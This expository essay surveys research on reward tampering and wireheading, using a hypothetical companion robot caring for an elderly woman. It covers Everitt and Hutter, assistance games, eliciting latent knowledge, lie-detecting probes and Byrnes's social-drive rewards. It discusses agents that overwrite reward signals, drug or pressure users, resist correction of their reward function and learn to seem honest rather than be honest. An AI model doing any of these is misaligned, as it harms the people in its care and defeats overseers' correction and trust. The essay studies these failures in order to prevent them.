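In his 2013 note on the delusion box, Hibbard compared such an agent to himself. Like the people in Byrnes's example, he refuses an addictive drug because of what he values now, including his relations with his wife. He conceded that the method needs an accurate model, but thought that agents without one would fail in simpler ways first, as a person who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself.

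### Protecting the function and protecting its inputs

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, which helps clarify what Dewey's and Hibbard's ideas each achieve. Judging future events by the present function removes the incentive to change the function, but it doesn't solve the problem of the tablet if the function still takes camera images as its input. Using the agent's beliefs as the input solves that problem, but a robot that expected to be scored by some later function might still want to replace it. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining the two remedies.

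An agent that judges by its present reward function may resist correction if that function is wrong. In another of their grid worlds, the designers want diamonds, but the first version of the reward function pays for rocks. The agent can walk past a user who will correct the function. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If the makers of Anna's robot first define "well" as "asleep for ten hours", such a robot would try to stop them from fixing the definition.

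Everitt and colleagues instead propose an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions, even though it won't. This agent has no incentive to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. The drawback is that it also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents.

Scoring beliefs also requires the reward function to read them correctly. Suppose the robot stores 90% confidence that Anna is well as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function reads the first number. If further training changes the format, the same confidence may become (0.1, 0.9), and the reward function would then favour evenings on which Anna is miserable. Even with a stable format, the robot could earn unintended reward by forming beliefs that the function misreads. Beliefs are also limited by the robot's evidence, so if nothing it observes reveals whether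 Anna's smiles are sincere, its beliefs won't reveal that either.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Hibbard's method requires someone to write the utility function. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wanted to keep the convenience of an ordinary reward, which lets people train an agent without defining what they want. By analogy with Nozick's experience machine, they say a reinforcement learner would enter the machine, while an agent with utility defined on the state of the world would not.

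In their set-up, a person or program observes the state of the world, s, and gives it the reward it deserves under the true utility function, u\*. The agent receives that reward only after a possible distortion, d_s:

r = d_s(u\*(s))

The distortion d_s leaves the number unchanged when the equipment works properly, but turns every number into a 1 after the robot overwrites its register. The subscript s indicates that the distortion is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change it.

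The agent doesn't know u\*. It has a set of candidate utility functions, gives each a probability, and uses the rewards it receives to work out which is right. Everitt and Hutter prove that this doesn't prevent wireheading by itself. Once the agent has received a reward of 1 in some state, the only candidates left are those that give that state a 1. The utility it expects under its future beliefs therefore equals the reward it expects, so it behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner.

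Their chess example shows how this goes wrong. An agent is two-thirds sure that losing is worth −1 and one-third sure that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its reward signal at 1, which it would then treat as proof that losing is good. It expects a utility of 1 from this plan, so it chooses to arrange the evidence to support the goal that is easiest to reach.

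The remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. For any state, the agent predicts both the reward it will actually receive, whatever the condition of its sensors, and the reward the true utility function would give, allowing for the agent's uncertainty about that function. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that might result.

Losing with a rigged signal fails this test, because the first prediction puts the probability of a reward of 1 at 100% and the second puts it at one-third. Losing without rigging the signal passes, but its expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that under the restriction the reward drops out of the calculation, and each action's value becomes the expected utility of the resulting state under the agent's present beliefs about u\*. The agent can still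 learn from the rewards it receives. They compare this to looking for milk in the fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't change your mind about whether there is any, but seeing some should.

A toy version had 20 states, made from five situations and four kinds of distortion. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose the distortion that gave the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to undistorted states.

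The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The two predictions must agree whenever the equipment is honest. To arrange this, the designers need a few situations in which they are sure that it is. Two were enough in the toy version.
- At least one action must pass the test.
- Distortion must not happen unless the agent deliberately causes it.
- None of the candidate utility functions with much weight may itself value a distorted signal. A function meaning "maximise the number received" fits every reward the agent could ever get, so no evidence counts against it.
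- The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences to later work.

The third condition is a poor fit for smiles. Anna sometimes smiles to be polite, so the detector can send a 1 on an evening she hated, even if the robot hasn't tampered with anything. A robot that trusted those rewards would gradually conclude that u\* is about smiling. Everitt and Hutter also say that their result doesn't prevent someone else from distorting the agent's signal, so it doesn't protect against Anna's nephew and his tablet.

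### Assistance games

Politeness is easier to handle if the robot never treats a smile as a reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, on what each of them does, and on a parameter θ that stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a range of possibilities and has to infer θ from what the human does.

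The robot's goal, fixed from the start, is to satisfy the human's preferences, whatever they turn out to be. It doesn't adopt those preferences as its own. If it learns that Anna wants coffee in the morning, it should want Anna to have coffee, not want coffee for itself.

In this design a smile matters only for what it reveals. Suppose the robot tells Anna a joke and gives even odds that she enjoys its jokes. From experience, she smiles 90% of the time when she enjoys one and 30% of the time when she doesn't. After a smile, the probability that she enjoyed it is

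0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now the robot considers the tablet, where the recording shows a smile whether or not Anna enjoys anything. The same sum gives 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5, so a robot that knows how the smile was produced learns nothing from it. The result is also 0.5 for a drug or a threat that guarantees a smile.

The game also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that expects her to act as if she were alone would conclude from this that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that expects her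 to be teaching will then make 50 of each, worth 50. By the same reasoning, Anna should stop smiling politely at bad jokes, because the smiles misrepresent what she enjoys.

The robot's conclusions depend on the 90%, 30% and 100% figures, which Everitt and colleagues note it can't learn from data within the game because it never observes θ. The designers have to supply them, usually by assuming that the person acts more or less rationally, which isn't true of someone the robot has drugged. If the robot applied the ordinary figures to a drugged person, it would treat every smile as a good sign. A robot seeking evidence may also go too far, for example by interrogating Anna about her feelings until she cries. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also take θ to be constant, so their game can't represent a change in Bob's preferences after he encounters a conspiracy theory.

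### The four options under each design

The table assumes that the designers have met each design's conditions and, for the model-based robot, have correctly defined "Anna is well".

| Option | Utility of histories | Utility of the world model | Reward as evidence, with the restriction | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Anna company | Good if the function recognises good company | Best | Best, once honest rewards have taught it what she likes | Best, and it learns more about her |
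| Play a recording | Depends on whether the function marks down using the tablet | Useless | Forbidden | Useless, even as evidence |
| Pressure or drug Anna | Depends on whether the function marks it down | Harmful | Forbidden if a forced smile counts as a distortion | Harmful |
| Overwrite the register | Useless | Useless | Forbidden | Useless |

The last three designs seem to produce the robot the makers wanted. They do so by assuming that the robot's model and utility function both contain something that represents how Anna is really doing.

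### The pointers problem

A reward defined on the state of the world requires finding the person in the agent's learned model, which is the symbol grounding problem. Hibbard noted in 2012 that designers can write the utility function only as a description to match against whatever structures the model turns out to contain. A description such as "the thing that looks like this photograph" will also match a tablet displaying the photograph.

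John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described the wider difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people's values are about latent variables, things they infer but never directly sense. We want other people to be happy, not just to look happy, but a happy person's smile and a rictus grin can look the same. We also care about strangers we will never meet, whose happiness doesn't affect anything we see or do.

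Latent variables belong to a particular model of the world and needn't match anything in another model or in reality. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied by merely believing they are. An AI with an accurate world model has no variable for the happiness of ghosts, so it can neither satisfy the wish nor say what satisfying it would mean. If the AI adopted the person's model instead, it would have the variable but make worse predictions.

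Anna probably has some wishes like this. She may want to do right by her late mother, or want her sister to be "settled", a word she couldn't define. In an assistance game, the robot can be uncertain about how much Anna values each outcome, but the game assumes that both players share a list of outcomes. Wentworth doubts we can say what it means to learn her values until we can say which parts of the world, if any, her concepts correspond to.

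He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Trees are a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and seeing one helps to predict what others will be like, so even an alien would have reason to form the concept. "Anna" should be a fairly easy case, since a robot that lives with her can't predict much of what happens in the house without a concept of her. "Anna is well" is a less certain case, because people who agree on all the facts about her life may still disagree about whether she is well.

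Showing people the outcomes and asking them to choose doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if its picture includes news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice a massacre that goes unreported, so the AI learns that people prefer massacres to stay out of the news.

### An honest answer or a convincing one

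The makers might not need to find the variable themselves if they could ask the robot about it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied how to train an AI to answer such questions truthfully.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI could predict that video only by working out what the thief would do, so in some sense it knows that the diamond will be gone.

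The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it goes on telling the truth in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
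- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and answers with that.

In the easy cases the person is always right, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. When the thief uses the picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people who label the easy cases make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

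For Anna's robot, the makers would train a reporter to answer "Is Anna well?" and use its answers as the reward. If training produced the human simulator, the reward would depend on whether Anna would look well to an observer, and the robot would again have a reason to use the drug. More cameras would make her harder to fake, but Christiano and colleagues don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect something from their own AI.

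The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical camera footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward by responding to any hidden difference between them, such as whether someone has touched the camera's wiring, without saying where the diamond is.

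*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that some of these worries are correct. It considers training in which an agent's answers are graded against the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will report the evaluator's guesses instead of its own beliefs. For example, if Anna's sister does the grading and always mistakes a polite smile for a real one, the best-scoring answer to "Is Anna well?" is whatever her sister would think.

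Friedl and colleagues' other main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method looks only at behaviour and doesn't otherwise prefer one capable agent to another, it may still produce an agent that predicts the evaluator. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings, which might avoid the problem. The proofs also assume that people and agent share one set of variables, so they don't address the pointers problem, which the agent's makers would also face in practice.

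Telling the AI who is grading it can make training less neutral between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, stating the quality each time, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The makers could have a stranger, the nephew and the sister grade the robot's answers in turn, then ask the robot how someone who knew everything would grade them. This works only if the robot generalizes from these graders to one who knows the truth, rather than to a very observant person who can still be fooled.

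### Reading beliefs out of trained networks

Researchers have made quick progress on methods for examining what happens inside a model. The usual tool is a probe, a small program that learns to predict a fact from the activity inside a larger network. To test probes, researchers build models whose outputs don't reveal information encoded inside them. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts that Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared, and found that probes on the middle layers could often still recover the right answer. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it.

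The strongest results so far are in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to detect when a language model states something it believes to be false. In most of the transcripts, the false statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the researchers could label it without guessing what the model believed.

They then tested the probes on lies that couldn't be identified from the wording. Two models denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one had it, so the same sentence was a lie from one model and true from the other. One probe scored 99.5%, meaning it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest denial 99.5% of the time. With a fixed cut-off, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. In a related test, probes picked out transcripts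 that contained a model's true hidden goal with a score of up to 99.7%. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in the same setting.

Sometimes a single question is enough to find out what a model believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that estimated a model's underlying belief about an event from many of its responses, then checked how well the model's answer to one question about the event's probability could replace them. For the best models, that answer accounted for more than 90% of the full estimate's predictive power. Weaker models gave much poorer summaries of their own beliefs.

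These results make the human simulator seem less inevitable. If Anna's robot answered "yes, she's well" while its internal state indicated that she wasn't, a probe like Hollinsworth and colleagues' might well detect the mismatch. But that probe compares a statement with the model's belief, so it would miss a robot whose concept of "well" means "smiling", because that robot believes its answer.

Researchers can check a probe most easily when they know the true answer. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) fits a separate probe to a learned world model for each physical variable in a simulator. The simulator supplies the correct values, and the paper compares the probes' errors with those of a control trained on shuffled answers. The makers could test a probe for Anna's position in this way, but not a probe for how she is faring, because nothing supplies the correct values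 for that.

A probe that has been right all year can also fail when it matters. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) warns that a probe can be accurate even though the network's behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on structure the probe ignores. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that these methods mostly reveal what someone can decode from a network, not whether the network uses it. A probe might find "Anna is well" in a robot whose choices depend on a different variable, one that has so far always agreed with whether Anna is well.

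### If "Anna" also covers a good simulation

Suppose the makers define the robot's utility on a variable that has tracked Anna's welfare perfectly for years. The variable could equally represent whether Anna herself is well or whether something with her face, memories and manner is well. The two have always had the same value because, so far, only Anna has fit the second description.

Then the robot becomes able to run a convincing simulation of Anna on a computer in the cellar. Keeping the real Anna company still gives her a 0.8 chance of being well on a given evening. The simulated Anna is content every evening, because the robot sets her mood. If the variable has the narrow meaning, the simulation is worth no more than the tablet was. If it has the broad meaning, the simulation scores 1.0, so the robot goes to the cellar instead of keeping the real Anna company. If the robot's utility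 adds up over everyone who fits the description, it can increase that utility by getting more computers and running more simulations.

None of the protections in this section would stop the robot. It hasn't deceived itself, since it knows where the simulation is running, and it hasn't altered its sensors or its utility function. It wants accurate beliefs and will check carefully that the simulated Anna is content. An assistance game has the same weakness if the robot's model of "the human" includes the simulation, because the robot could then serve a player whose preferences it has chosen. Whether the simulation has feelings is a serious question in its own right, but the woman upstairs is alone in either case.

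The makers could try to exclude the broad meaning by showing the robot recordings, chatbots and actors during training and labelling each one "not Anna". They could also define the utility on the robot's tracker, which follows one woman from room to room, instead of on a description that others might fit. Both measures should work against fakes that people can recognise. But if a simulation were good enough to fool the labellers, they would label it "Anna" in the training data.

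## Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

The people who label "Anna" for the robot can only label what they can recognise. Human brains have to connect reward to learned concepts of particular people without any labellers. They often succeed, since many people care about a sister and would not accept a recording in her place. Byrnes has puzzled over how brains do this since 2019, partly because programmers might be able to copy the method. So far he has a hypothesis, and he is open about which parts are guesses.

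### Behaviorist and non-behaviorist rewards

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the outside world, as the smile detector's reward does. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of curiosity rewards, which some AI researchers use. A program earns reward for meeting something new, and what counts as new depends on what the program already expects. Byrnes thinks an agent trained by reinforcement needs non-behaviorist rewards to be kind, but that having them isn't enough, because curiosity wouldn't make a robot kind.

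Byrnes objects that behaviorist rewards miss whatever nobody sees. Suppose the makers of Anna's robot punish it for lying. They can only punish the lies they catch, so "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" produce the same training signal. Rewarding good conduct has the same flaw. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. He expects that robot to want people to notice it following the rules, which is different from wanting to follow them. A reward function with access to the robot's thoughts could treat the two desires differently if it had some way to interpret those thoughts, which carry no labels.

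### From a face to a feeling

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, the amygdala and a few other areas learn everything a person knows. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain inborn circuits, including the brain's reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises this picture as a "remarkable synthesis" of the research. The inborn circuits have no concept of sisters or jobs. The hypothesis therefore has to explain how the news that a man's sister got the job could reach them in a form they can use. Byrnes proposes roughly these steps:

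1. Inborn detectors respond to rough signs of another human being, such as a face, a way of walking, a voice or a certain kind of touch. When one fires, it switches on a flag that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of one's own species.
2. A learned "person predictor" picks up patterns in the cortex that tend to accompany the flag. It can then switch the flag on by itself, so a name or a memory is enough when nobody else is in the room.
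3. The flag briefly cuts off attention to signals from the man's own body. For a fraction of a second, the part of his cortex that represents feelings settles on whatever feeling best fits the rest of his current thought. Since the thought is about his sister, the feeling is the one she seems to have.
4. A learned "feeling predictor" translates that feeling into a signal the inborn circuits can use, such as "pleasure". The circuits now receive the pleasure signal and the flag together, which means that somebody else is pleased, and they turn this into reward.

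This is Byrnes's answer to the symbol grounding problem. The feeling predictor learned to recognise pleasure from the man's own pleasures, while he was attending to his own body. It only has to recognise the same pattern when the flag indicates that the pleasure isn't his, so the reward function never has to find "my sister is happy" among many unlabelled patterns.

The brain also needs to distinguish another person's feelings from that person's effect on us. In Byrnes's example of a tyrannical boss, one predictor learns that talking to her is stressful for her employee. The feeling predictor, which learned only from the employee's own bodily feelings, responds when the boss herself seems stressed.

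The echo in the third step is much less than people usually mean by empathy. Byrnes says that even "simulation" may overstate it, because it could be just a learned association between the sight of someone and a feeling. The echo also carries only feelings. The man may work out that his sister is looking at a saxophone, but his hypothalamus has no signal for saxophones, so it can't reward him for the discovery.

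### Sympathy and approval from one circuit

Byrnes adds two quantities that set the sign and size of the reward. One registers whether the other person feels like a friend or an enemy. The other is a brief rise in bodily arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with that person. In simplified form:

reward = friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × stakes × the other person's apparent feeling

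*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) sorts the results by whether the other person is thinking about you at the time:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

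Approval Reward needs no separate circuit. Byrnes suggests that people's inborn detectors respond strongly when someone turns to face them or makes eye contact, and at such moments the other person is usually thinking about them. Much of the circuit's training therefore involves other people's feelings about oneself. This could also explain why kindness and the desire for approval don't always go together. A woman who hardly reacts to a voice across the room, but always reacts to eye contact, would come to want approval more than she wants other people to be well. Byrnes predicts the same tendency in thrill-seekers and others with generally low arousal, though he says he hasn't checked.

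He is less confident about the later parts of the hypothesis. He is sure of the inborn detectors and the learned predictors, feels "pretty good" about the shift of attention and the echo, and calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified. The preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still calls itself a sketch.

### The spider under the bed

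A reward that can follow from a belief alone solves a problem that Byrnes illustrates with spiders. When someone sees a big spider, an inborn detector triggers a negative reward. A spider hidden under the bed is just as dangerous, but the detector doesn't respond to it. Suppose the person's value function first rates the hidden spider at −0.6, because it resembles a visible one. If reward came only from the detector, the hidden spider would bring a reward of 0 every time. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rating would shrink to −0.3 and then to −0.15. The person would soon be satisfied with closing their eyes as a way to deal with spiders.

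Byrnes's solution is to put the generalisation inside the reward function. A predictor learns which thoughts go with the jolt, and its output can set off the jolt. Believing there is a spider under the bed now brings a real reward of −0.6, so the rating doesn't change. In the same way, a man can be miserable because his sister is ill three hundred miles away, although he can't see or hear her.

The person predictor could still unlearn. Each time the man thought about his absent sister, the silent detectors would in effect label the thought "no person here", and after enough of these lessons her illness would stop bothering him. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this by letting the person predictor learn only while the inborn detectors are firing. When nobody is present its learning rate is zero, but it goes on responding to thoughts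 as it did before. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

What a predictor learns also depends on what the person is thinking about at the time. Someone who sees a spider while daydreaming about Taylor Swift should learn to fear spiders rather than Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks an inborn reflex first pulls attention to the spider, so the predictor learns from thoughts about the spider.

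He calls his account of the person predictor oversimplified, and taken literally it does have a gap. A predictor that learns only when people are present gets no examples of what isn't a person, so something else would have to stop it from flagging everything as a person.

### Omega and the aliens

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* applies this to a thought experiment. Omega, an all-powerful being, offers Byrnes a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will get into the eye of an intelligent alien, so far away that no signal from there could ever reach him. In exchange, Omega will prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV. Nobody will ever know, and Byrnes presses the button. Every day Omega offers a worse deal. By day ten, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse, and he refuses to press it.

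Byrnes compares himself to an AI that earns behaviorist rewards in a laboratory. When the AI bends a rule slightly and benefits without anyone noticing, its training reinforces undetected rule-breaking, and the next violation can be larger. Omega's offers escalate in the same way and are just as secret, but they don't train Byrnes to accept worse ones.

The difference, he argues, is that pressing the button does have a consequence for him, because thinking about the aliens' suffering gives him a negative reward, which he compares to stubbing a toe. These aliens have no faces and speak by gurgling, so they wouldn't set off his inborn detectors even if he met them. But his person predictor learned from being around people to respond to the idea of someone suffering, and it doesn't unlearn this when he is alone with Omega.

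To press the button and think about something else, Byrnes would first have to consider that plan, which means thinking about the aliens. On his hypothesis, the plan is already unpleasant at that stage.

He later writes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, that he had given too much credit to the pauses in learning. Pausing by itself produces phobias and caution, not kindness. The Omega case turns out differently mainly because the reward depends on the belief that the aliens are happy.

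One reader objected that at least 1–5% of people would go on pressing, and that fear of being caught restrains most people more than compassion does. Byrnes largely agreed, but he uses the example only to show that such a motive is possible, which is all a designer needs from it. The evidence is still just his own report of what he would do. His refusal might also come partly from pride, since he would not want to be someone who traded a planet for a drink.

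### The robot and the tablet again

Suppose the makers build all of this into Anna's robot, and her nephew plays the recording. The inborn detectors fire because they respond to simple patterns and have no access to what the robot knows. The flag therefore comes on even though the robot knows the face is a recording.

Knowing that the smile is a recording can change the feeling the robot echoes, because that feeling has to fit the robot's whole thought, not just the smile. If the thought is "this is an old video, and Anna is alone upstairs", the best fit may be loneliness. If the robot is thinking of the tablet as a sheet of glass, there may be no feeling to echo. But smiles go with happiness so regularly that some of the association would probably survive, as it seems to when people cry at films. The stakes should also fall, because a recording can't help the robot or turn against it. Knowing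 about the recording would therefore shrink the reward, but would cancel it only if the echoed feeling or the stakes fell to zero.

Byrnes speculates that until a cultural change in the Near East around 1300–800 BC, realistic images generally "seemed alive" to adults, who fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other idols. He thinks images mostly stopped triggering social instincts afterwards. If he is right, people have to learn to see a picture as only a picture, and a robot might not learn this.

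Some invented numbers show when the tablet would tempt the robot. Since Anna counts as a friend, the reward is stakes × feeling:

| What the robot is attending to | Stakes | Feeling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna on a good evening | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| The recording, known to be one | 0.2 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| The thought of Anna alone upstairs | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Anna in the week after her mother's death | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

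On a good evening, the robot gets more reward from sitting with Anna than from watching a video on the tablet, and thinking of her upstairs would spoil the video. When she is grieving, sitting with her brings a reward of −0.8, while the tablet brings +0.2 as long as the robot can avoid thinking about her. Such a robot would keep Anna company on good evenings but avoid her when she is grieving and needs company most.

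Playing the recording repeatedly would also teach the person predictor to treat recordings as people, because the predictor learns each time the recording fires the detectors. The feeling predictor would not be affected, since it learns only while the robot attends to its own feelings. The nephew could therefore change what the robot treats as a person without changing what it recognises as pleasure. A living-face sensor would help only against fakes it can detect.

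The drug in Anna's tea is harder to rule out, because it might really make her feel good. Sympathy Reward responds to how people feel, so it gives the agent a reason to drug her. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes writes that sympathy gives even humans some motivation to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks, or to put them in experience machines against their will. He thinks Approval Reward usually outweighs this motivation, because other people would be appalled. He expects a very powerful AI motivated by sympathy alone to do something like strap everyone to tables on heroin drips.

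An AI with both rewards would need the right balance between them, because very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would have no effect. Byrnes reasons that some setting in between should work, but he doesn't know which. He also worries that sympathy could still override the other reward if the AI nudged social norms year by year until people approved of the drug. He hopes that an AI that took pride in respecting people would notice the pattern and object to it.

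### Teddy bears and suffering friends

The flag can turn on for the wrong things. Byrnes gives the example of an AI so concerned about the welfare of teddy bears that it spends resources on them that people could have used. He thinks something like this has already happened to a person, Blake Lemoine, who tried to help Google's language model LaMDA.

In principle, anyone who enjoys other people's happiness has a motive to regard something as a person if it would then seem happy, as the smiling recording would. Byrnes looked for this effect in humans and found little sign of it. He notes that people don't generally watch films in which the characters are happy and successful throughout. That is mildly reassuring about the tablet, although people may also avoid such films because they lack a plot.

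Shutting out people who suffer is a more familiar failure. If a friend's pain is unpleasant to think about, a person can end the unpleasantness by helping her or by looking away. They can also focus on something other than her face, persuade themselves that she is fine, or come to see her as unimportant or as an enemy. Byrnes expects all of these to happen, because each reduces the negative reward.

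Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever do pay attention to a suffering friend. Batson's experiment adds to the puzzle, because most of the women who felt for Elaine offered to take her shocks even when they could leave. If Sympathy Reward only made her pain unpleasant to think about, more of them might have left and thought about something else. The Omega argument is part of the answer, since a plan to abandon Elaine is also unpleasant to think about. But in Byrnes's account, reliable care depends on more than Sympathy Reward: people like to think of themselves as compassionate, anxiety brings their attention back to a problem, and love and other social drives also play a part.

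### Admiration and the imagined observer

Much of that help has to come from Approval Reward, which has a serious flaw of its own. An AI far more powerful than people could get admiration by brainwashing them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes both sides of a debate about this between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist adds that such an AI might then modify people's brains so they could feel more adoration than any human ever has.

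The optimist replies that approval doesn't have to come from anyone real. Byrnes thinks people imagine how they look in others' eyes perhaps thousands of times a day, and get a little reward whenever the imagined observer is impressed, which is how he explains pride. The observer may be Jesus or a cartoon character. Someone who wants to be worthy of a cartoon character has no reason to brainwash it, because it doesn't exist.

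The pessimist answers that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have their hero compliment them. The optimist replies only, "Oh shush. That's very uncommon."

An imagined observer is a kind of simulated companion, and the person imagining it decides what it says. Pride can restrain someone only if the observer's verdict is hard to change at will. Most people do seem to find it hard, since a man who has just betrayed a friend can't easily picture his hero applauding. But an AI that could edit its own memory might be able to revise the observer as easily as a fan-fiction writer revises a scene. The fact that fan fiction is uncommon among people is weak evidence about such an AI.

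The two sides also disagree about power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist infers that an AI too clever to be caught would lack this deterrent, and adds that people with unchecked power often start to behave badly. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he led Singapore for some thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

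A closer look at the shame gives the optimist a better argument. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he is hardly bothered by annoying someone with an opinion he is confident is right. This pattern fits pride in being honest rather than fear of disapproval. He concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they don't arise automatically.

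### Learning to seem honest

Pride in honesty is useful only if the AI first learns to be honest. Suppose its makers make it want the approval of one good man, Hugh. Hugh approves when the AI tells him the truth, and also when it merely seems to. He therefore expresses approval every time the AI is rewarded, including times when it was not honest.

Byrnes expects the robot to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. To predict what happens next, it needs to know how it comes across, because that determines how Hugh reacts. Stopping its training early would therefore leave a robot that has learned to seem honest without being honest.

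Byrnes sees more hope in pride that grows out of something the agent already likes. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. Or he might start by loving the taste of wine, then come to admire other people who love it and want to be like them. Similarly, an AI with an inborn dislike of confusion might come to admire clear thinking and take pride in thinking clearly. Byrnes thinks he became scrupulous about honesty this way. He isn't sure how this second route works, and one of his two voices calls the resulting plan a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan".

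### Keep updating or freeze

The agent learns all of these reactions from labelled experiences, so someone has to decide how long the learning should continue. Byrnes calls this choice the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", where a visceral reaction is an immediate sense that something is good, bad, honest or dishonest.

If the makers keep updating the reactions, they must keep supplying labels, and eventually the labels will be wrong. New technology will produce situations that the labelling rule wasn't designed to handle, such as a perfect recording that sets off the face detectors. The agent will then learn to approve of those situations.

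If the makers freeze the reactions, the labels can no longer mislead the agent, but its world model continues to change. A reaction that once responded to "Anna is in pain" may later respond to a pattern that means something different, or to nothing. New ideas can cause this as well as new events, so it could happen even if the robot stayed at home and read books.

As Byrnes describes it, the brain's arrangement is a compromise in which the person predictor pauses its learning when someone is alone. This protects concern for absent people, but it doesn't protect against a fake that fires the detectors, because learning resumes whenever they fire. The reactions can also get stuck. Someone with a phobia may still fear garden spiders after years and thousands of harmless encounters, because the idea of a spider triggers the fear, which then seems to confirm the idea.

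Byrnes says he used to reject one plan because of the first danger, switch to another, then reject that one because of the second. He now regards both dangers as facts of life, since human societies face them too. If forced to choose, he would mostly keep updating, as people do. He would also try to postpone the problem by having an AI give advice before it changes the world, and rely on the AI to look ahead and protect the values it already has.

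### Culture, reasoning and evolution

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks Byrnes overstates the role of inborn instincts. In a comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that people learn much of their morality from culture and extend it by reasoning. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century felt that all suffering everywhere matters equally, but some people now feel this strongly because they encountered the idea often enough for it to spread from their world model into their value function.

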